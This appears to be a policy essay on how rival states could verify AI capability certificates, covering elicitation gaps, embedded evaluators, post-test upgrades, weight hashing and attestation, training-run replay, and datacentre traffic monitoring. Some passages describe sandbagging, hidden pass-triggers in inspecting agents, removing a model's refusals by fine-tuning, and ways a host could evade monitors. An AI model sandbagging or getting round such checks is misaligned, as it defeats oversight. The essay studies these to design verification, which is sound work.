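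In weapons fields, the test items are dangerous. A question about making a pathogen spread more easily is useful only if the inspectors know the right answer, so the answer key is part of a recipe. Demonstrations are more dangerous, because the inspectors would have to write out a correct solution and give it to the host to find out whether the model could have produced one. Questions about nuclear weapons could also reveal what the inspectors' government knows. Inspectors could substitute harmless proxy tasks, but states would have to agree on them.

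### The trade-off

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that would reassure one state also shows it where the other is vulnerable. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI and illustrates it with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

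The trade-off between access and secrecy is worst when permitted and forbidden activities share a facility. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. An article in War on the Rocks places AI datacentres between the two, since they are easy to spot but serve both commercial and military users. A model is closer to the fermenter than a datacentre is, because the same weights may be used to draft office emails and to find zero-day vulnerabilities. A host therefore cannot show inspectors only the dangerous part.

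A little notation shows when a deal is possible. Let $a$ be the amount of access, $f(a)$ the chance that the inspectors clear a dangerous project, and $X(a)$ what the host expects to lose by allowing that much access. More access lowers $f$ and raises $X$. If the rival will accept a false-clearance rate of at most $f^*$, and the certificate is worth $V$ to the host, the two can agree only if some level of access satisfies both

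$$f(a) \leq f^* \quad \text{and} \quad X(a) \leq V$$

In the earlier example, $f^*$ was about 4 percent. If inspectors can get the rate that low only with full access to the weights, and the host values the secrecy of its weights more than the certificate, no deal is possible, even if both states would prefer one.

Better technology does not necessarily help. The article in War on the Rocks is about monitoring computing power, but its argument also applies to model tests. Improved AI tools let monitors detect more from a given set of data, which lowers $f$, but also infer more secrets from it, which raises $X$. A host has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future tools as well as current ones.

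### Releasing only a verdict

The obvious solution is to keep the scores and transcripts secret and release only whether the model is above or below the threshold. War on the Rocks calls the general property *filterability*. Inspectors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it is conjecture whether monitors of computing power could achieve this against a hostile state.

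A verdict does reveal little, but verdicts add up. Suppose a rival knows only that a model's time horizon lies between one minute and 1,000 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. If the rival can choose the threshold each time, every verdict halves the range, and after $k$ verdicts the uncertainty is

$$\frac{16}{2^k} \text{ doublings}$$

With five verdicts, the rival could locate the horizon to within half a doubling, or about three and a half months of progress if capability doubles every seven months. States would therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and make it hard to change. Even then, the rival would learn roughly when the host's models crossed it.

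The bigger problem is that a verdict without evidence convinces only those who trust the inspectors. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

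METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

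Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster. The argument is serious and would apply even more strongly between states, because the best evidence about how close a project is to automated research is also a guide to getting there.

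The reference models for Kaur's positive controls need not belong to the host, so inspectors could publish how often their procedure detects these models without revealing anything from the inspected project. A rival could then estimate the procedure's miss rate. The reference models would need as much protection as any other dangerous model.

### Four ways to protect both sides' secrets

A *trusted execution environment* is protected hardware that runs only approved code and can attest to what it ran. The host would load its weights in encrypted form, the inspectors would load their tests, and both sides would approve the program that runs the tests and reports the result. Neither side would see the other's secrets, and the attestation could help show that the inspectors had tested the right model. Nvidia's chips already support a version of this. But Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that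 existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The chips would presumably sit in the host's building, where its engineers could take them apart.

A mutually trusted datacentre would house the hardware in a building that all parties have inspected and believe will not leak. Scher and Thiergart discuss it as a place to re-run samples of a state's declared computing and call it "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and think that states could verify rules about datacentre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their scheme combines such a datacentre with special verification hardware in ordinary ones. For model tests, the host would have to send its weights to a building its rival had helped to design, where a single security failure would expose them.

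Both schemes also make elicitation harder. Testers usually improve a scaffold by reading transcripts of failed attempts. If the protected hardware outputs only a verdict, the inspectors will not know whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the scaffold had a fault, such as deleting the model's notes. A test that leaks nothing is therefore likely to have a large elicitation gap, and a knowledgeable rival will assume that it does.

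An AI evaluation agent that both sides build together and trust might close that gap. It would read transcripts, rewrite scaffolds and fine-tune the model inside the protected hardware, and report only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI could check complex properties of a model without exposing secrets, but that this needs favourable developments in AI.

So far the evidence is discouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Each state would also suspect the other of hiding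 a trigger in the inspecting agent, such as a phrase that makes it report a pass. Checking for such a trigger is much like checking a model for sandbagging, and in the auditing game a team with access to the weights judged only two of five models correctly.

The fourth approach needs no special hardware and has inspectors work beside the developer's staff. Inspectors can ask which scaffold works best, read the code themselves, and may hear from worried employees. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note that more physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't yet exist. This approach reduces the elicitation gap the most, but it also exposes the most secrets.

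### Access in practice

Most outside testing has been quick and voluntary. According to its account of external testing, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 so that METR could estimate the model's time horizon and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, could test its knowledge of virology. When SecureBio tested Astra in 2026, it agreed to five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. If national inspectors worked at that speed, they would have little chance of matching the host's elicitation.

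Government testers also depend on companies' consent. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These tests showed that two governments can share a procedure, although these two are close allies.

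The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, request access that includes the source code, and fine a developer that does not provide it. NPR notes that the Act recommends, but does not require, that developers use outside evaluators. The Commission has leverage because companies want to sell in Europe, so it would have none over a foreign government's secret project. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

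Money is another constraint. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of the American testing centre, now called CAISSI, at only $15 million, and AISI's at nearly $90 million. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together, their spending would average at least $400 million a year, more than 25 times CAISSI's budget.

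*Embedded evaluators* work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic gives newer partners less access, and those in its lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

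OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, they may see checkpoints, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

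OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages either. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

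OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. The assessors' right to describe their own restrictions is useful because readers can then give the findings less weight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of the agreement.

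These arrangements show how much access developers will grant, but they are not capability inspections. OpenAI's assessors will mainly study whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would detect it, so a rival would not learn from their findings how well the models can hack.

### When the inspector is a rival

Developers fear leaks even among friendly parties. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

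Neither would do much against a rival state, because its inspectors would report to the government from which the host most wants to keep its secrets, and would return home afterwards. Redactions would not help either, because they only limit what inspectors publish after seeing the evidence. With a rival, the host has to keep the inspectors from seeing its secrets at all, by relying on protected hardware or refusing access.

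International inspection would also change the evaluators' bias. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free use of their products, and its work on unreleased models, encourage "a cordial relationship". Accenture helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. Critics therefore worry that evaluators will be too lenient. A rival's inspectors would have reason to be too harsh, since a false alarm could slow the host down or justify more intrusive visits. The host would fear frequent false alarms, and third countries might distrust a refusal as much as they now distrust a company's own assurance.

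Host states would surely demand the right to choose their inspectors, as companies do now. Mother Jones reports, for example, that OpenAI approves individual members of some assessment teams. A state could use this right to keep out spies, but also to keep out the people who are best at elicitation.

It's also unclear who would inspect on China's behalf. Lee and Hedlin write that China has no equivalent of the American testing centre and that several ministries and agencies share AI oversight. They add that many of the most technically experienced people work in private institutes with no authority to demand access to a company's best models. A Chinese government that cannot yet test its own companies' models thoroughly would have trouble judging tests of American ones, and would have little reason to believe British or American inspectors. An international staff might be more credible to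 both sides, but its members would still come from countries with their own interests. Few people outside the leading AI companies also know how to get the best out of a frontier model.

States could reduce the exposure by matching inspectors' access to a model's test results. A model that scored far below the threshold when tested in protected hardware would be certified without further questions, because even a large elicitation gap would not bring it near the threshold. Inspectors would ask for fine-tuning, staff interviews or the weights only when a model came close. This would spare most projects the deeper inspection, but the rival would learn from a request for more access that the host had a model near the threshold, which is when the host would have the most to hide.

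## Capability added after the test

Even if the host grants enough access for an accurate test, a rival also has to believe the third premise, that the model will stay below the threshold for as long as the certificate lasts.

### Four ways to strengthen a certified model

After the inspectors leave, the host can train the model further, write a better scaffold, let it use more computation on each task, or combine it with other models.

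| Change | Trace an inspector could check | How the inspector might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights no longer match those tested | The host trains a copy and leaves the certified file alone |
| Better scaffold | New code in the host's records | The program is small and runs on any computer |
| More computation per task | Heavier chip use, longer logs | It looks like ordinary use by more people |
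| Combination with other models | Logs of calls between models | The other model runs somewhere else |

Only further training changes the weights, and inspectors can detect that with a *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file it was computed from. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the hash taken at the test with the hash of the model in use. The hash can also cover the code that runs the model, so inspectors would detect a new scaffold inside the protected hardware. But a scaffold can run on a laptop that sends prompts to the certified model, which leaves the hash unchanged.

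Developers can improve a model after its first large training run with little additional computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most of the techniques surveyed, it would have needed more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training computation, so a state that watched only for large training runs would miss it.

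In one example, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to judge answers, chose the best. Together they beat a single model with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much computation to train. The method used about 200 times as much computation per answer, so it would at least show up in chip use.

The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that favored their own methods. Many of the gains were also confined to one field, and the models are now old. Two studies from 2026 examine the effect of extra computation on an unchanged model.

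*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The paper also drew on AISI's hacking tests, which had similar rules.

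Larger budgets raised scores substantially in hacking, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work, although the mathematics test had only 12 problems. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget therefore understates newer models' abilities more, and the error would grow if inspectors kept the same budget for years.

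In half of the main experiment's runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. This feedback helped most on expert knowledge and on one set of software tasks. It is realistic for a host attacking its own copy of a rival's software, because the host would see whether each attack worked.

More computation does not always raise a model's score much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger token budget barely improved one anonymous model's success rate on the Cybench hacking tasks, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed. Inspectors therefore cannot correct a score for a limited budget by multiplying it by a standard factor, and have to test each model at several budgets.

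McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve across levels of computation. A certificate could then state the budget it covers, for example 100 million tokens per task. But the models AISI tested on a simulated network attack were still improving at that limit, and a rival could not see how many tokens the host used afterwards.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how much a model can change under the same name. The version AISI tested in April 2026 finished the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

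The success rate doubled, but ten runs of each version are too few to show that the newer one was better at this task. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 percent.

Besides its success on Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint's results on other hacking benchmarks also suggest that it was stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these benchmarks into an index and put the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in AI progress (range 3 to 13 months). The earlier checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5 months). Roughly four months of progress may therefore separate two checkpoints that Anthropic called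 by one name, although the ranges overlap.

An inspectorate would worry more about the timing than the size of the gap between the two versions. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the stronger version on 7 April, the day it announced the model, but AISI's April report described the weaker one. If that report had been a certificate, it would not have covered the version in use on the day AISI published it. A certificate would therefore have to name a particular set of weights, because a product name can cover several.

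### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Inspectors could try to anticipate later changes by making the model as dangerous as they can before they score it. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, which it could not take back.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve it in biology and hacking. They compared its performance with that of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level of danger in both fields.

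The refusals almost disappeared, and the model kept its general abilities. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, the two were about equal on average.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither the original nor the retrained model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, and none added more than four percentage points. They found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early, and that practice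 at hacking did not fix these problems.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the weights.

The gpt-oss result is the best evidence that inspectors could make the third premise hold for a particular set of weights. If the strongest version a capable team can make is still well below the threshold, smaller changes by the host probably won't take the model over it. The modest gains also suggest that Davidson and colleagues' estimates may be too high for current models. Many of the techniques they surveyed improved models that had received little post-training, whereas OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, so there was less left to gain.

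But the study covers one model, now more than a year old, and newer models may gain more. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that further training on the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, not the exact version OpenAI released.

A state could also make up for a model's weak skills by having it try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them, which they think may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who can fail in private.

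OpenAI used its best training methods because it wanted to know the answer, whereas a host that wants a certificate has a strong incentive to do the training badly.

### How long a certificate lasts

Testing the strongest version shows how much room a model has below the threshold. The pace of progress then gives a rough idea of how long that room will last. Let $h$ be the measured time horizon, $T$ the threshold, $u$ the factor by which the test understates the model, and $d$ the time in which horizons double. The certificate's life is

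$$L = d \log_2 \frac{T}{u h}$$

This is the earlier formula for a warning line, solved for the time until the next inspection.

Suppose inspectors measure a horizon of 4 hours and the threshold is 32 hours, a figure chosen for illustration. The model is then three doublings below the threshold. If horizons double every four months, the certificate lasts about 12 months. But if the model's true horizon was already 16 hours, only one doubling remains and the certificate lasts about 4 months.

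| True horizon on the day of the test | Life if horizons double every 4 months | Life if they double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, as measured | 12 months | 24 months |
| 8 hours | 8 months | 16 months |
| 16 hours | 4 months | 8 months |
| 32 hours | None | None |

For every factor of two by which inspectors underestimate the true horizon, the certificate is valid for one doubling time less. If they underestimated it by a factor of eight, all three doubling times would be gone and the certificate would have been false from the start.

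Statistical uncertainty alone can shorten a certificate by several months. With the same threshold and a four-month doubling time, METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, would support a certificate lasting about 14 months. The upper end of METR's range, 350 minutes, would support one lasting about 10. A cautious inspectorate would use the upper end and shorten the certificate further to allow for poor elicitation.

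The doubling time is uncertain as well. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Three doublings would take two years at the November rate and about 14 months at the February rate. Inspectors who had issued a two-year certificate in November on that basis would have had to shorten it three months later, although the model had not changed.

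A more basic problem with using this trend to set a certificate's expiry date is that it mostly tracks successive new models, each of which the developer trained anew or trained further. AISI fits its curve to the most capable models at each point in time, and says that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. A model with frozen weights does not improve at that rate. It gets stronger only when someone writes a better scaffold, runs it with more computation or combines it with something else, and the weights will probably limit these gains at some point.

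So the 12 months in the example are better read as an estimate of when the project will have a model above the threshold. Even that estimate assumes the project keeps up with the leading developers. A project that has fallen behind might advance faster than the trend by copying others, and one that has stopped training new models might not advance at all.

Inspectors would need to know how much of the general progress carries over to the frozen model's old weights. If a quarter of it does, which is a guess, the model's effective doubling time would be 16 months. Its certificate would then last 48 months if the measurement was right, or 16 months if the true horizon was 16 hours. But an average rate is a poor guide to a single model, whose improvements come in jumps. Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, which is more than one doubling at once, if a score can be compared with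 a horizon at all.

### Expiry dates and retests

The simplest rule is for each certificate to expire after the shortest time in which its test result could plausibly go out of date. If a state declares twenty models and each certificate lasts four months, inspectors have to carry out 60 inspections a year in that state alone. They would also have to start each one well before the old certificate expires, since a rival cannot tell whether a certificate lapsed because the inspectors were slow or because the host is hiding something.

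A rival may lose confidence before the expiry date. Suppose that after the inspection it puts the chance of danger at 1 percent and thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance each month that the host will push the model over the threshold. After about two months, the rival's estimate will reach 2 percent, the most it would tolerate in the earlier example.

Retesting after certain events would waste less effort than retesting on a fixed schedule. One obvious trigger is a changed hash. Another is a new technique that works on many models, because an old certificate may no longer hold even if the host has done nothing. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about companies' safeguards, which may need updating when scaffolds improve even if the model stays the same. Inspectors could keep a few reference models and try each new technique on them. If a technique raised a reference model's horizon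 by more than the margin in existing certificates, they would retest the models closest to the threshold. This would work only for techniques the inspectors knew about, and a host would keep its best ones secret.

States could also limit how much a host may change a certified model. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often alter a model between outside testing and release. They suggest that, if this cannot be stopped, developers keep a cryptographically secured record of changes so an inspector could confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can greatly affect capability. Fine-tuning that used less than 1 percent of the original training computation produced some of the largest gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

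*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes limiting the capability added after testing by having American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with access to logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors would measure how much capability each round of post-training adds, and could forbid the company to deploy a model that had gained too much. They could also see which skills the training data targeted, and allow training for safety or medicine while restricting other kinds. They would be able to monitor how much computation a company uses to run models internally, and limit how long AI agents may work on their own.

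Inspectors with that much access could detect changes that don't alter the weights, since new scaffolds would appear in the code and heavy use would show in the chip records. They would still have to measure the added capability, and would face the problems of elicitation and sandbagging again after each round of training. The limit would also have to apply to the total gain since the certified version. If a host may extend the model's horizon by 10 percent per round, eight rounds will more than double it.

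Inspectors can instead include the likely changes in the original test, so that the host can make them later without asking. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and adding a safety buffer for future enhancements. They point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and considered the model to have reached the danger level once it passed half the tasks. The certificate could then cover the model and anything the host could make from it with less than a stated amount of further training.

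Inspectors need to test a model with at least as much retraining as a host could do undetected. If they can detect any retraining that uses more than 10,000 chip-hours, they need to have tried at least 10,000 chip-hours themselves. If they tried only 1,000, a host could use 5,000 and go beyond what they tested without their noticing. Better monitoring of chips would therefore make the tests cheaper by reducing the retraining inspectors have to do.

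Limits on computation would not guard against better scaffolds, because writing one takes a good idea but very little computing power. Inspectors would have to leave a safety margin for such improvements and issue certificates that expire soon.

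## Model identity and undeclared stronger models

A certificate with a cautious expiry date is still worthless if the inspectors tested the wrong model. The fourth premise is that they tested the model the host declared, and that the project has no stronger one. Checking a model's identity is mostly an engineering problem, and there has been progress on it. Ruling out a stronger model is harder, because inspectors cannot learn what other models the host has by testing the declared one.

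### Comparing two runs

A host could give the inspectors a weak model and go on using a strong one. To catch this, inspectors have to compare the weights they tested with the weights the host runs later, but the host will want to keep both secret. Inspectors can compare hashes of the weights instead. Nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash, so a match is good evidence that the weights are the same. The host can safely share the hash because nobody can work out the weights from it.

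A bare hash proves little, because the host could run one file and report the hash of another. The hash has to come from the hardware that ran the model. In a trusted execution environment, the procedure goes like this:

1. The host and the inspectors agree on the code that will run, and record its hash in a reference list.
2. The inspectors send the hardware a *nonce*, a random number that they have never used before.
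3. The hardware loads the model and computes a hash of the weights, the code and the settings.
4. It signs the hash and the nonce together, using a private key that only the chip holds.
5. The inspectors check the signature through the manufacturer's public records, check that the nonce is theirs, and compare the code with the list.

When the host later uses the model, the inspectors send a new nonce and the hardware repeats the procedure. If the hashes match, the same weights and code ran both times. Without the nonce, the host could save a signature from the test and replay it while running something else.

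Researchers have built or designed versions of this for lower-stakes purposes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes nearly the same steps for an agency that uses AI to assess funding applications. The agency puts its reference list in a public log, so it cannot quietly change which model counts as approved. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware also signs hashes of the inputs, which would let inspectors show that a score came from the agreed test questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closest to an inspection, with a single signed statement that ties the model's hash to its test result. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks the hash again and does not run the model if the hash has changed.

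Developers often compress a model after training to make it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a different hash even though the model is almost the same. *Attestable Audits* addresses this problem by having the protected hardware do the compression and sign a statement that links the two hashes.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the method's feasibility as medium and thought it would take one to four years. They considered the problem mostly solved in principle, but NVIDIA's protected mode then worked with only one chip at a time, and a frontier model needs many. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the protection now covers several chips at once and encrypts the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA says that its newer Rubin platform extends the protection to a whole rack.

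Physical access remains a problem. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, assumes that the chips are trustworthy and leaves physical tampering out of scope. That is reasonable for a company renting chips in a guarded cloud, but not for an inspection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access have already defeated the latest protections of all three chipmakers that offer them. A host that extracted a chip's private key could sign any hash.

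Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector who checks a signature from an American datacentre has to believe that neither the American manufacturer nor its government can forge signatures.

If the model is on public sale, inspectors can check its identity without examining the hardware, by repeating some of their tests through the public interface and comparing the scores. But a rival worries most about models that the host uses only internally, and this check doesn't cover them.

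### Tracing where the weights came from

Inspectors could find out how the host made the model, which matching hashes do not show, by re-running part of its training. During training, the host records the data and settings and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The inspectors choose a segment, load the checkpoint at its start, repeat the training steps on a machine both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the run's final checkpoint has the same hash as the model they tested, this links that model to the recorded training run.

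Scher and Thiergart say this could verify practically every property of a training run, including the data. That would also help against sandbagging. If a host had trained its model to fail without a password, the examples that taught it to fail would have to be in the record, or the re-run would not match. They rated the method as medium and one to five years away, partly because it needs a mutually trusted datacentre.

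The inspectors would re-run only a sample of the record, so their chance of catching a falsified segment depends heavily on the sample's size. Suppose they re-run 60 of 1,000 segments at random. If the host falsified 5 percent of the segments, the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of re-running at least one of them. But the host may need to falsify only one segment, where the declared run jumps to weights that came from somewhere else, and then the chance is 6 percent. The inspectors could improve it by having the protected hardware measure how far the weights moved in each segment and re-running the segments with the largest jumps. The host could spread the jump over many segments in response, but random checks would then be more likely to catch it.

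Rounding errors complicate the comparison. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the order slightly changes the result, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. If inspectors allow a tolerance, a cheating host can try to hide changes inside it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a checker can reproduce a model's output bit for bit, even on different NVIDIA chips, if the host records enough about the original computation. That result applies to running a finished model. Training involves far more communication between chips and is harder to reproduce.

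Re-running could also fix a weakness in the access arrangements described earlier, under which inspectors fine-tune a model on the host's computers and have to trust the host to do it properly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses the same problem for customers who pay a company to fine-tune the company's secret model. The company divides the model's layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass between blocks, and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer then picks a few blocks and training steps, and protected hardware recomputes only those. Inspectors could use this method to check that the host had trained the model on their demonstrations.

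A hash can't show whether the host has changed the model slightly since the test or replaced it completely, because both produce a new hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secured record of changes, which they call an *audit trail*, and this would solve the problem. Each entry could contain the hashes of the old and new models, a description of the change, and the hash of the previous entry, so that nobody can rewrite one entry without invalidating all the later ones. Inspectors could then follow the trail from the model they tested to the one in use and add up the changes.

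*AIBoMGen* (2026) is a small working prototype that produces a signed record linking a trained model to its data and settings. The platform that does the training holds the only signing key, so in an inspection the host would be vouching for itself unless the inspectors kept the key. The host can also train a second model from any entry in the record without adding the new model to it.

### The Glass Perimeter

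*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a datacentre without relying on chips that both sides trust. Supporters have nicknamed one version the Glass Perimeter because only optical fibre connects the two sides' electronics.

A datacentre communicates with the outside world over a limited number of fibres. The inspectors install a device on each fibre to hash all the traffic and send them only the hashes. To check that the device sends nothing else, the host puts an *optical splitter* on the device's outgoing line. This piece of glass has no electronics and divides a beam of light into two identical copies. The host reads one copy, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the device is not leaking secrets.

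The host stores the traffic itself. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the datacentre, together with the weights and whatever else is needed to repeat the computation. Each side's computers repeat it and compare the results, and only a verdict leaves the room. The host cannot invent innocent data afterwards, because the invented data would not match the hash.

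A host could still try to hide messages in network packet fields whose values are arbitrary, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. Either side could misuse the power to choose the numbers, so both contribute. Each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its choice after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them.

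By the bound used earlier for runs of failed tests, 300 clean random checks would mean less than about 1 percent of traffic is in violation, and 10,000 would lower that limit to 0.03 percent. These limits do not depend on the size of the datacentre. Suppose a site sends out 1,000 terabytes a day and the host tries to smuggle out a one-terabyte file of weights. With 10,000 checks a day on randomly chosen slices of equal size, the inspectors would expect to hit the smuggled data ten times. Spreading the transfer over a year would not help the host, because the inspectors would make 365 times as many checks.

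The scheme is much weaker against a host that leaves its secret model inside and uses it sparingly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya's later working draft, gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If a hidden model produced 1,000 of those answers, 10,000 random checks a day would have only about a 19 percent chance of catching one within a year. A thousand answers a day would be too few to run a business on, but they might be enough to help a small team write the next model's training code. The inspectors could improve their odds by concentrating on suspicious-looking traffic, but the host would expect this and could try to make its traffic look ordinary.

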